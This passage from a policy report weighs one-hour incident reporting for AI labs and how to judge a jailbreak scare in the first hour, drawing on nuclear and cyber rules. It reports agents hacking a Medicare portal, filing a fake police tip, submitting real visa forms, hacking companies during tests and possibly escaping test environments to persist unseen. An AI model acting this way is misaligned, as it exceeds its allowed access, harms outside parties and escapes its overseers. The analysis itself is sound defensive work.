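The first clock therefore ran for up to 54 days and the second for at least 29. The third ran for another 14 days, until the prime minister made the breach public, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. California's 15-day deadline would have given it until 27 August, two weeks before the email.

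According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it took 29 days because it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A one-hour target is meant to prevent developers from waiting for a complete account before they report.

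The Australian government then caused further delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it only nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. A developer could send a notice within an hour and still leave officials uninformed for a week if it uses the wrong address.

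In Philadelphia, most of the delay was in detection. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip about ten weeks later and told the police within about two weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The total delay deserved criticism, but a stricter notification deadline would have removed only a small part of it.

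The visa applications show how an error can be repeated when nobody detects it quickly. An Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. If someone had noticed the May application at the time, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the model submitted the other 19.

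OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in the month it happened, far faster than in the other cases. It reported to the EU AI Office, which judged the content of the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

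Outsiders sometimes start the second clock. On 28 September, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about crude attempts to hack its national library's website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

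A one-hour target wouldn't have helped developers detect the problem much sooner in any of these cases. They needed better monitoring of their agents. A capability scare is different because it usually begins when someone else reports a problem or a researcher sees a test result. By then the developer has been alerted, and it controls most of the remaining time before officials are told.

### How nuclear plants report within minutes

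American nuclear power plants have worked to deadlines of this length for decades. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the accident began at about 4 am on 28 March 1979, and the operators did not declare an emergency until nearly 7 am. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its emergency-planning rules the following year. The current sequence, set out in the NRC's regulations for reactor licensees, is as follows:

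1. Instruments or staff observations show that the plant has passed an emergency action level, a threshold written down in advance. The operators must be able to assess the condition, classify it and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of having those indications.
2. Within 15 minutes of the declaration, the plant must be able to notify the responsible state and local authorities.
3. The plant notifies the NRC immediately after that, and no later than one hour after the declaration.
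4. The plant reports any worsening, any change of class and the results of later assessments as they come. If the NRC asks, somebody stays on an open line.

The hour in the third step starts at the declaration. A plant that used every minute allowed would notify the local authorities, who might have to order an evacuation, after 30 minutes and the federal regulator after 75.

The operators can move this fast because they choose from four classes, which the NRC has already defined:

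| Class | What it means | Expected release of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Possible loss of some of the plant's normal level of safety | None that needs a response off the site |
| Alert | Actual or possible substantial loss of safety | Small fractions of the levels at which officials would protect the public |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | Not expected to exceed those levels beyond the site boundary |
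| General emergency | Actual or imminent substantial damage to the core, with possible loss of containment | May exceed those levels off the site |

Loss of electrical power shows how the thresholds work. Under the industry's standard scheme, the shift supervisor declares an unusual event if the plant has lost all power from the outside grid for 15 minutes, and an alert if it has been down to a single source of power for that long. Losing every outside and on-site alternating-current source is a site area emergency, or a general emergency if the loss is prolonged. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the power failed or predict what will happen to the core.

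The class also determines much of the response. An alert brings in extra technical staff, and in a general emergency the plant must recommend to the state how to protect people nearby. State and local authorities agree to the thresholds before a plant first uses them and review them with the plant every year, so they already know what "alert" means when the plant reports one.

In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a 15-minute limit for classifying emergencies and warned licensees not to use that time to repair the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. AI developers would face the same temptation. A lab that thinks it can block a jailbreak by evening has a reason to wait and report the problem and the fix together.

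There are limits to the comparison. A reactor has gauges for temperature, pressure and power, and engineers have spent decades working out what their readings imply. No gauge shows how dangerous a model is, and the test scores that come closest are poor guides to risk. However, some of the facts that matter in a scare are about as easy to observe as a loss of power. An illustrative scheme might have these classes:

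- An outsider has made a specific claim that the lab has not yet checked.
- The lab has reproduced the dangerous output.
- Records show that someone outside the test has used the method against real targets.
- The developer has lost control of the weights or of a running agent.

In the worked case, the lab would be in the lowest class at 14:00. If its engineers got the same attack code from the model at 14:40, the lab would move up one class, even if nobody yet understood why the safeguards had failed. The scheme would only give the lab and the government the same name for the situation while they worked out the marginal uplift, which is what Anthropic and the government argued about in June. It wouldn't measure that uplift.

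### Cyber deadlines of hours

Several governments have set deadlines of a few hours for cyber incidents, where the facts are often as unclear as in an AI scare.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Review within 30 days of the end of the response |
| China, other network operators | 4 hours | Same |
| Singapore, banks | 1 hour from discovery | Analysis of the root cause within 14 days |
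| Singapore, owners of critical computer systems | 2 hours from becoming aware | Further details later |
| EU, financial firms | 4 hours from classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours from becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report, then a month after that |
| EU, other essential and important organisations | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware | Fuller notification at 72 hours, final report a month later |

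The Chinese rules took effect in November 2025 and apply to incidents above a set severity. When a critical-infrastructure operator reports a major incident, the rules also give its supervising authority half an hour to tell the national cyberspace and police authorities. In Australia, the equivalent step took nine days. Under the Chinese rules, an operator that can't yet determine the cause or likely effects may report the basic facts and add the rest later.

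Singapore's rule for banks is the closest match to the one-hour target. The Monetary Authority of Singapore applies the rule only to malfunctions and security incidents that have a severe and widespread impact on a bank's operations or materially affect its customers. A bank can usually tell within minutes whether customers can withdraw money. An AI lab has a harder job because the harm in a capability scare may not have happened yet.

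The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The first deadline alone could tempt a firm to classify slowly, but the second largely prevents this. A developer could copy this arrangement by starting its hour when officials ask a question or its own staff raise the alarm, whichever comes first, so that debate about whether the alarm is justified doesn't delay the start.

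The EU's wider cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires organisations to warn officials of an incident before they have to explain it. Within 24 hours, they must say whether they suspect malicious action and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours, they must give an initial assessment of its severity and impact. The probable root cause can wait for the final report. A day is too long to wait for the first warning of a capability scare, but reporting in the same three stages would work well.

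### Is an hour too soon?

The main argument against a one-hour target is that early reports are often wrong. In June, Anthropic spent an afternoon on calls with officials, and its statement that night still left out the exploit code. Services Australia took five days after OpenAI's email arrived to confirm that the flaw existed. A developer that makes a firm claim after an hour may have to withdraw it the next morning, when officials have already acted on it.

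Some governments have also retreated from very short deadlines. The US Transportation Security Administration gave pipeline operators 12 hours to report cyber incidents in 2021 and extended this to 24 hours a year later. A 2021 Senate bill would have set a 24-hour deadline for critical infrastructure, but the law Congress passed in 2022 allows 72 hours. China's 2023 draft rules set a one-hour deadline for ordinary network operators too, but the final version gave them four hours. These rules apply to many organisations, including some with few security staff, so the longer deadlines suggest that a universal one-hour duty would be a mistake. They are weaker evidence against a one-hour duty for only the largest AI developers, which are few and rich.

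A second objection is that reporting distracts the people who are fixing the problem. In a lab, perhaps a handful of engineers understand the safeguard that failed, and they are the people officials would most like to question. NIS2 states that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident. Lawyers also slow reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal protection for such reports would help, but it has to be agreed before the scare.

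The usual reply is that the first notice can be short and provisional, and most of the rules above rely on this. New York's form requires only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more may file an amended report. Nuclear plants also send a brief standard form first. One person outside the technical team can write a notice of that length in ten minutes, if the developer has decided beforehand who will write it and who must approve it.

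This answers the worry about distraction better than the worry about error. Officials may still treat a provisional notice as settled, or take drastic action because of it. The nuclear scheme reduces that risk by attaching a modest response to the lowest class, but officials who receive an unexplained alarm from a lab have to choose their own response. Since skilled testers can jailbreak every leading model, a notice for each jailbreak would also overwhelm a federal centre with a $10 million budget. The one-hour deadline makes sense in two situations: when officials have asked, and when the developer thinks someone outside the company may need to act that day.

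The strongest evidence for fast reporting in those situations is the timing of the June suspension. A 24-hour deadline counted from Amazon's warning to the Treasury Secretary on Thursday would have expired at about the time the Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday, depending on the hour of the call. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on Sunday, when both models had been offline for two days. Once officials contacted Anthropic, they reportedly gave it 90 minutes.

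One hour is a reasonable target because it fits inside the only official deadline known from a real AI scare, and because banks and nuclear plants already work to similar deadlines. But this evidence doesn't prove that 60 minutes is the right number. It would also support a 90-minute target, and Singapore's two hours for critical computer systems might do almost as well.

A rough answer can also be enough. With the illustrative costs used earlier, officials would take the same steps whether the chance of a real hazard was 8 or 12 per cent.

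In the worked case, the lab could follow the nuclear sequence almost unchanged. By 14:15, a named person would confirm to the officials that the lab had received the message and was treating it as real. By 14:30, the lab would tell them how it had classified the event for now and what its staff were checking. At 15:00, it would give its first answer, marked as provisional, with a time for the next one.

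## What can a developer find out in the first hour?

A prepared developer can usually tell officials within an hour which model a report concerns, who has access to it, whether it is still running, what the company has restricted and whether its own staff have reproduced the reported result. It usually can't yet explain why the safeguards failed, how far the problem has spread or who is behind it. Cybersecurity teams have long worked with the same gaps, and most guidance for AI incidents builds on their procedure.

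### How cyber teams handle an incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-61 revision 3, sets out the standard American procedure for responding to cybersecurity incidents. When the previous edition came out in 2012, a team could usually deal with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

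| Stage | What a cyber team does | What a lab would do in a capability scare |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes a policy, assigns authority, keeps logs and backups, rehearses | Keeps records of each model's versions, users and controls |
| Detection | Monitors networks, machines and staff activity, and takes reports from outsiders | Monitors accounts and agents, and reads messages from outside testers |
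| Triage | Checks that the incident is real, then estimates how severe and urgent it is | Tries to repeat the reported result |
| Evidence preservation | Collects logs and other data, and records its own actions | Saves the requests, the outputs, the model version and the safeguard settings |
| Containment | Stops the incident from spreading | Blocks an account, a function or the whole model |
| Recovery | Restores systems and checks them before reuse | Fixes the safeguard, tests the fix and reopens access |

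The guide distinguishes an event, which is anything observable that involves a computer system, from an incident, which harms or threatens a system or its information, or breaks a law or policy. A capability scare begins as a report of an event, and triage determines whether that event is an incident. Nelson and colleagues say teams should rank incidents by risk rather than handle them in the order they arrive. Relevant factors include the importance of the system, the stage the attacker has reached and how easily the organisation can recover. A lab that receives a dozen jailbreak reports in the week of a launch needs a similar rule.

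The guide also suggests naming a lead for each incident. The lead is often responsible for protecting the investigation's records, which may describe unfixed flaws.

Containment can conflict with investigation. Some teams divert an intruder into an isolated copy of the system to watch what the intruder does. According to the guide, the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may break into something else in the meantime. A lab has the same problem with a suspicious account, since closing it stops the requests but also alerts the user that somebody has noticed.

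NIST's guide gives no target times for these steps, so a lab has to time its own staff to learn what it can do in an hour. The 2025 edition also leaves out most of the practical detail, on the grounds that methods change too fast for a single document to cover.

### When the AI system is the source of the trouble

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adapts this procedure to AI agents. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Many are standard cybersecurity measures, such as giving an agent access only to what its task requires. The differences arise because a cyber team normally defends its own machines against an intruder, while a lab's agent may be damaging someone else's machines.

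The lab then has the agent's instructions and the commands it ran, while the victim has the records of what those commands did. The agencies therefore tell developers to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework that follows the NIST guide, separates the model provider's responsibilities from those of the company using the model.

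Confirming that an agent has stopped is also harder. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to map beforehand any place where an agent could persist, especially channels for copying the model's weights or running the model unmonitored. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that agents could use such places to leave notes and work together in secret. In an hour, a lab can confirm that it has ended the agent's process and check the places it has already mapped, but it probably can't rule out that the agent persists somewhere nobody thought of.

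An agent may also act differently when given the same instructions again. If a model produces a certain piece of attack code on one attempt in four, a single attempt to repeat the result will fail 75 per cent of the time. Ten attempts will all fail about 6 per cent of the time. A lab that tells officials it could not repeat a result should also tell them how many times it tried.

Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people can't read so much data. Johnson reports that the federal guidance warns against relying on AI alone. An AI search may be the only way to cover days of traffic in an hour, but models sometimes invent results, so a person should read the original log entries behind any finding that goes to officials. If the search finds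 nothing, the lab can check whether it picks up requests already known to be in the logs.

Neither guide closely fits a jailbreak, which is probably not a control incident. The definition of a cybersecurity incident is broader in one way, because it includes violations of acceptable use policies. It would probably cover a customer's jailbreak of a model to write attack code, but probably not a jailbreak by a partner's authorised testers.

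More specific guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting in May, lists an update of SP 800-61 and new resources for model developers as future work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, offers early guidelines that include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. They concern the training of models, but the model in the worked case is already on sale.

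### Severity scores

The US government scores cyber incidents from 0 to 100 so that it can decide which to deal with first. As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, an analyst assesses an incident in eight categories:

- functional impact
- observed activity
- location of the observed activity
- actor characterisation
- information impact
- recoverability
- cross-sector dependency
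- potential impact

Each possible answer has a score, *r*, and each category has a weight, *w*. The total is the weighted average:

score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₈*r*₈) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₈)

The total determines a colour-coded priority level, from baseline to emergency. An emergency is an imminent threat to lives, the stability of the national government or wide-scale infrastructure services.

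A weighted score works best when the harm has already happened. In the worked case, the lab could give low scores in several categories by 15:00, because nobody has reported a broken service or missing data. Potential impact would be much harder to score. Suppose this category has a fifth of the total weight, and the lab scores it at 10 because the attack code is simple, while officials score it at 90 because they fear what else the model could do. Their totals would differ by 16 points even if they agreed on everything anyone had observed. Anthropic and the government had much the same disagreement in June, and a single number would have hidden the reason for it.

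AI developers have no common scale for incidents yet. NIST, NSA and CISA tell them to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until the agencies finish that work, two labs could score the same event differently, so officials need the facts behind a score. The four illustrative classes based on the nuclear scheme are cruder, but a lab can assign them within minutes because they depend on what its staff have seen rather than on a forecast.

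### Which questions an hour allows

The easier questions mostly concern the company's own product and its own actions.

| Question | Usually answerable in an hour? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version is it? | Yes | The company's records show which version answered a request |
| Who has access? | Yes, by the categories the company records | Account records show customers and plans, but perhaps not nationality |
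| Is it still running? | Yes for a chatbot, partly for an agent | An agent may have left something active elsewhere |
| What has the company restricted? | Yes | Its own staff made the changes |
| Can its staff repeat the result? | Usually | They need the exact requests and a safe place to run them |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | Rarely | Engineers may have to test several safeguards separately |
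| How far has the problem spread? | Only in part | A search takes time and covers only the company's own service |
| Who is behind it? | Rarely | Names, payment details and internet addresses can all be false |

Products with different names can use the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so a report about either product was relevant to both. A lab should tell officials about every product that uses the model, including versions that only its own staff can use.

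Nelson and colleagues write that the magnitude of an incident is often one of the hardest things to determine. They warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets. According to Johnson, many of the AI labs' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Such a wide estimate suggests that nobody was counting. A developer that reports "no evidence of wider misuse" after an hour should also say how much it has searched.

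An organisation needs an estimated 30 minutes to prepare and complete CISA's incident form, including the time to gather information, according to the agency (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form asks what kind of activity the organisation saw, such as malware, hacking or an insider threat. A lab would also have to test its model, and CISA's estimate may be optimistic, but it suggests that a basic factual report within an hour is realistic.

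### Two false alarms from cybersecurity

In November 2011, a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found that somebody had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The state's intelligence centre reported on 10 November that a hacker in Russia had got into the system and that the pump had failed because the system kept switching on and off. The story was national news about a week later.

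The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said on 22 November that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system. He had been on a family holiday in Russia in June when the utility rang to ask him to look at some data. His user name was in the log next to the Russian address. Mimlitz told *Wired* that one phone call would have cleared the matter up, but nobody had called him before the report went out.

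The second case took days to resolve instead of weeks. On 29 December 2016, federal agencies published technical signs of Russian hacking, including a list of internet addresses, and asked organisations to look for them. Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, found that one of its laptops had contacted an address on the list and alerted the authorities. On the evening of 30 December, the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid.

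The laptop was not connected to the grid's control systems, and the paper corrected its story. By 2 January, officials were telling the *Post* that an employee had apparently set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account. The listed IP address also carried innocent traffic. Investigators found some criminal hacking software on the laptop but no sign that it was linked to the Russian operation.

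Somebody really had logged in from Russia, and the laptop had contacted the listed address. The mistake in both cases was to treat an internet address as proof of who was responsible and, in Illinois, also to treat a login in June as the cause of a breakdown in November. A developer could make the same mistake if it found requests for attack code from an account that seemed to be in China. The user might be a hacker, a student, or one of the company's contractors on holiday.

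These cases show how a first report can go wrong, but not how often that happens. They also suggest that it is worth spending a few minutes of the hour making phone calls. Attribution normally takes far longer than an hour, but sometimes the person behind a suspicious log entry is an employee or partner who can explain it at once.

### What to build before the scare

Searchable logs help to show how far a problem has spread. The evidence of OpenAI's Medicare breach was in the company's own records for weeks before anyone found it. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* relays CISA's warning that a log can be useless in a real incident if the data arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps. CISA recommends starting from the questions an organisation will need to answer. For a lab, one of these would be "Has any other account used this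 method since the release?" To answer it within an hour, the lab must already have stored and indexed the text of requests and outputs. Keeping these logs costs money and means holding more of customers' private data, and the logs reveal nothing about copies of the weights outside the lab's control.

A reserved test environment lets staff repeat a result without first finding spare computers. It should contain the current model with the same safeguards that customers get, since a result from a version with weaker safeguards wouldn't show what customers can get the model to do. The environment also has to be properly isolated, because a hurried attempt to confirm a dangerous ability could otherwise cause a real incident, like the one at Hugging Face.

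With such an environment, engineers may also be able to partly identify the cause. They can switch off one safeguard at a time and see whether the result changes. If the filter on incoming requests rated the jailbreak as harmless, for example, they could tell officials that the filter had missed it. They still wouldn't know why, or what else the filter would miss.

A developer that has tested its shutdown process can say with confidence whether something is still running. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, a policy that links defined scenarios to planned responses, and regular drills. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to build a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking their service and what could happen if they do nothing.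 A developer that has timed each option in a drill can tell officials that it needs, say, four minutes to block one account and twenty to withdraw one function. Before shutting down an agent, the developer should save whatever the agent has in memory, or it may lose evidence.

Someone must also have the authority to order the shutdown. Security Magazine describes how time is often lost as the decision passes upwards to someone senior enough to make it. It argues that a response plan should name the person with authority and that the organisation should protect that person from blame afterwards. By contrast, the federal guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. These aims conflict if the executive can't be reached. The sensible compromise is for executives to agree beforehand when a duty officer can stop a model alone, and to keep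 the decision to restart it for themselves.

These systems do little to establish who is behind an account. A developer with good logs can connect accounts that use the same payment card or unusual wording, but usually needs help from banks, internet providers or the police to link them to a real person.

### The worked case, minute by minute

In the worked case, the partner's message arrives at 14:00, and officials want advice by 15:00. The lab has all three systems, and its staff are at work.

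| Time | What the lab has done | What it can tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Named an incident lead and frozen the logs | Somebody is in charge and the records are safe |
| 14:15 | Confirmed that it received the message | It is treating the report as real |
| 14:25 | Repeated the test and got working code for 3 of the 20 programs | The partner's result is genuine |
| 14:30 | Given the event a provisional class | It has reproduced the dangerous output |
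| 14:50 | Given the same 20 programs to a rival's public model, which solved the same 3 | At least one other available model can do this |
| 15:00 | Searched 60 per cent of the traffic since Tuesday's release | It has found no other account using the method so far |

The lead first freezes the logs by suspending automatic deletion and making a copy that nobody can alter. Otherwise, evidence may disappear while people discuss what it means. The lead also calls the partner to ask for the exact requests, the times of the tests and the name of the account the testers used. The engineers need the requests to repeat the result, and the people searching the logs need the account name so that they don't mistake the testers for attackers.

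One group then tests the models while another searches the traffic and one person writes to the officials. The testers work in the reserved environment, so their attempts don't appear in the customer traffic that the second group is searching. The comparison with the rival's model helps the lab judge how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, but the lab doesn't need to settle that before it reports the result.

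The search is the least finished part of the answer. If it began at 14:10 and continues at the same speed, it will end at about 15:35, so the lab can give officials a time for the next update. Until then, a simple calculation shows how much comfort they should take from it. Suppose that before the search, the lab saw a 10 per cent chance that one other account had used the jailbreak, with its requests equally likely to be anywhere in the logs. A search of 60 per cent of the traffic would miss that account 40 per cent of the time. The chance that it exists, given that the search has found nothing, is:

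(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent

The search has cut the risk by more than half but not removed it. The search is stronger evidence against widespread use. If five unconnected accounts had used the jailbreak, the chance that all five were in the unsearched part would be about 1 per cent (0.4⁵). Both figures assume that the search recognises every instance of the jailbreak. The staff can partly check this by confirming that it finds the partner's own requests, but another user might have worded the same trick differently. They can also make the search more likely to find any misuse by starting with accounts that have asked about hacking before.

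This timetable is close to a best case. The model has been out for only three days, and the scare comes on a Friday afternoon, when the right people are at work. If the partner took an extra half-hour to send the exact requests, the lab would not repeat the result until about 14:55 and would have no comparison with the rival's model by 15:00. Without a reserved test environment, it might have only the log search to report. Either way, the lab should still answer at 15:00, list the unfinished checks and say when it expects to finish them.

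## What evidence separates a real hazard from a false alarm?

The most useful evidence is a comparison with other tools. If a jailbroken model lets people do serious damage they couldn't do otherwise, the hazard is probably real. If older or rival models let them do the same, it is probably a false alarm, although somebody may still find a more dangerous use for the jailbreak. The lab has to reproduce the reported result before making that comparison, and it needs to know who has access before recommending a response.

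### Seven tests in order

| Question | What a yes shows | What a no shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report authentic? | Somebody really got this output from this model | It may be a forgery, or concern another model or version |
| Can the lab repeat the result? | The model has the ability and the jailbreak unlocks it | The result was rare, or the lab tested badly |
| Does it succeed often? | An attacker could rely on it | An attacker needs time or skill to sort good output from bad |
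| Does it work on many kinds of request? | The safeguards have a general weakness | The weakness is narrow, as far as anyone has looked |
| Does the model beat other available tools? | Attackers would lose something if the lab restricted it | Attackers could switch to another tool |
| Can people outside the test use the ability now? | Harm could begin today | The lab has time while the method stays secret |
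| Can the lab cut off access? | A limited restriction may be enough | Officials have to protect the likely targets instead |

The quick tests come first because the rest are unnecessary if the report is forged. Staff can work on the questions about access while engineers test the model.

### Authenticity and repetition

The lab can check that a report is authentic by calling the partner on a number it already has and looking for the testers' requests in its own logs. Without these checks, it may spend the hour on an edited transcript or on output from a different model. A missing log entry doesn't prove forgery, because the testers may have reached the model through another company. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

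A failure to repeat the result is harder to interpret than a success, because weak testing can hide an ability. The lab's staff may have made too few attempts, given the model the wrong tools or copied the jailbreak badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that seven of the twelve AI companies whose policies it compares commit to "elicitation", which means testing a model in a way that brings out its full abilities.

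Testers often underestimate a model because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI says the refusals explain why GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed to do worse. The company counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A lab that fails to repeat a jailbreak should record whether the model refused or tried and failed, because a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked on that attempt.

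### How often it works

In the worked case, working code for 3 of 20 programs is a success rate of 15 per cent. With so few programs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), even if the partner chose them at random.

The lab also needs to know how many times the testers tried each program. If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twelve is:

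1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93 per cent

For its hacking puzzles, OpenAI gives the model twelve attempts. For attacks on web applications, it uses the success rate on single attempts, partly because repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect. The success rate over twelve attempts is more relevant if attackers can practise on their own copy of the target.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. Early jailbreak studies often used string matching, in which a program searches the answer for set phrases, such as typical refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains why newer graders that look for harmful content can also be wrong. An answer full of offensive language may not help with the request, and a dangerous answer may sound neutral. AI models used as judges also have biases.

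*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes grading the accuracy and substance of a model's answer against a reference answer. The researchers build the reference by splitting a malicious question into less harmful steps that a model will answer. A lab could do something similar for a biology scare, but it would probably need an expert to check the reference, which may take more than an hour.

Attack code is easier to grade because the lab can run it, but a crash alone does not show which flaw the model used. In the CyberGym benchmark, models try to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws. A crash counts only if the same code does not crash a version with the flaw fixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that leading models cause a crash at least 95 per cent of the time if they may use any flaw. A lab should therefore run attack code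 against the fixed program too, or it may credit the model with exploiting a difficult flaw when it used an easy one.

### How widely it works

To test a jailbreak's breadth, engineers can try it on a different kind of software flaw, then on another type of attack, such as writing ransomware. They should also test whether it works only in a single exchange or also in a long conversation or with an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this "depth".

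An hour of failed attempts to broaden a jailbreak is weak evidence that it is narrow. CNAS reports that within hours the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, but it needed days to extend the jailbreak to agents. In April 2026 the same institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After an hour of testing, a lab can say that it hasn't found a broader use, but it can't rule one out.

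A jailbreak can also get past a safeguard without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". At the end of June, it considered every reported Fable 5 jailbreak to have unlocked only requests within that margin or borderline ones. Officials who hear that a safeguard has failed should ask what kind of request got through.

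### Marginal uplift depends on the baseline

To measure marginal uplift, the lab has to choose a baseline to compare the model with. In a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, Anthropic uses the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been severe, but today it would score zero for capability gain because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

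OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses an older baseline. METR notes that it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent compares the model with a world without generative AI. The same output could therefore show no uplift by Anthropic's method and a great deal by OpenAI's.

A present-day baseline suits the first hour, when officials are deciding what they would gain by restricting one model immediately. It is a poor guide to longer-term policy because, if every lab compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, each release may seem to add little risk even as models become much more dangerous overall.

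The lab should also say who gains from the output. A novice may benefit from code that an expert could write in ten minutes. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain only when a jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. It lowers the score if most of the output is useless and an expert has to pick out the good parts.

Even an expert who learns nothing new from a model may be able to use it to attack faster or hit more targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. In the worked case, the rival's model solved the same three programs, but the lab should also compare the time, cost and number of attempts. If the lab's model did the work for a hundredth of the price, it would be more useful to a criminal.

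On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that gives no capability gain, or uplift, gets the lowest of five levels even if it is easy to find and works on every request. That is reasonable if the comparison between models is sound, but it gives a lab a strong incentive to choose easy tests on which every model does equally well. The company's defence in June also relied on uplift, so officials might want to choose some of the tests themselves.

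### Who can use it, and whether the lab can stop them

The number of people who know the jailbreak or could find it matters more than the number of customers. Anthropic gives a jailbreak its highest score for discoverability if it is already public or very easy to find, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. A secret jailbreak can still be a hazard if other people could find it, as they probably could in the worked case, where the partner's testers found the jailbreak within three days of the release.

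Before engineers tell officials that a block works, they should test it against rephrased versions of the reported prompt and count how many ordinary requests it also stops. The usual mistake in cutting off access is to block only the exact wording in the report and call the problem fixed. Under Anthropic's scale, the lab can raise the severity level if a quick fix is impossible because the jailbreak exploits one of the model's basic abilities, but it can't use its discretion to lower the calculated level.

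### From test results to a probability

The lab can use Bayes' rule to combine its results. The rule shows how far evidence should change a probability. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the lab, after reading the partner's message, puts the chance of a serious hazard at 10 per cent, meaning people could use the jailbroken model to do major damage they couldn't do with other tools.

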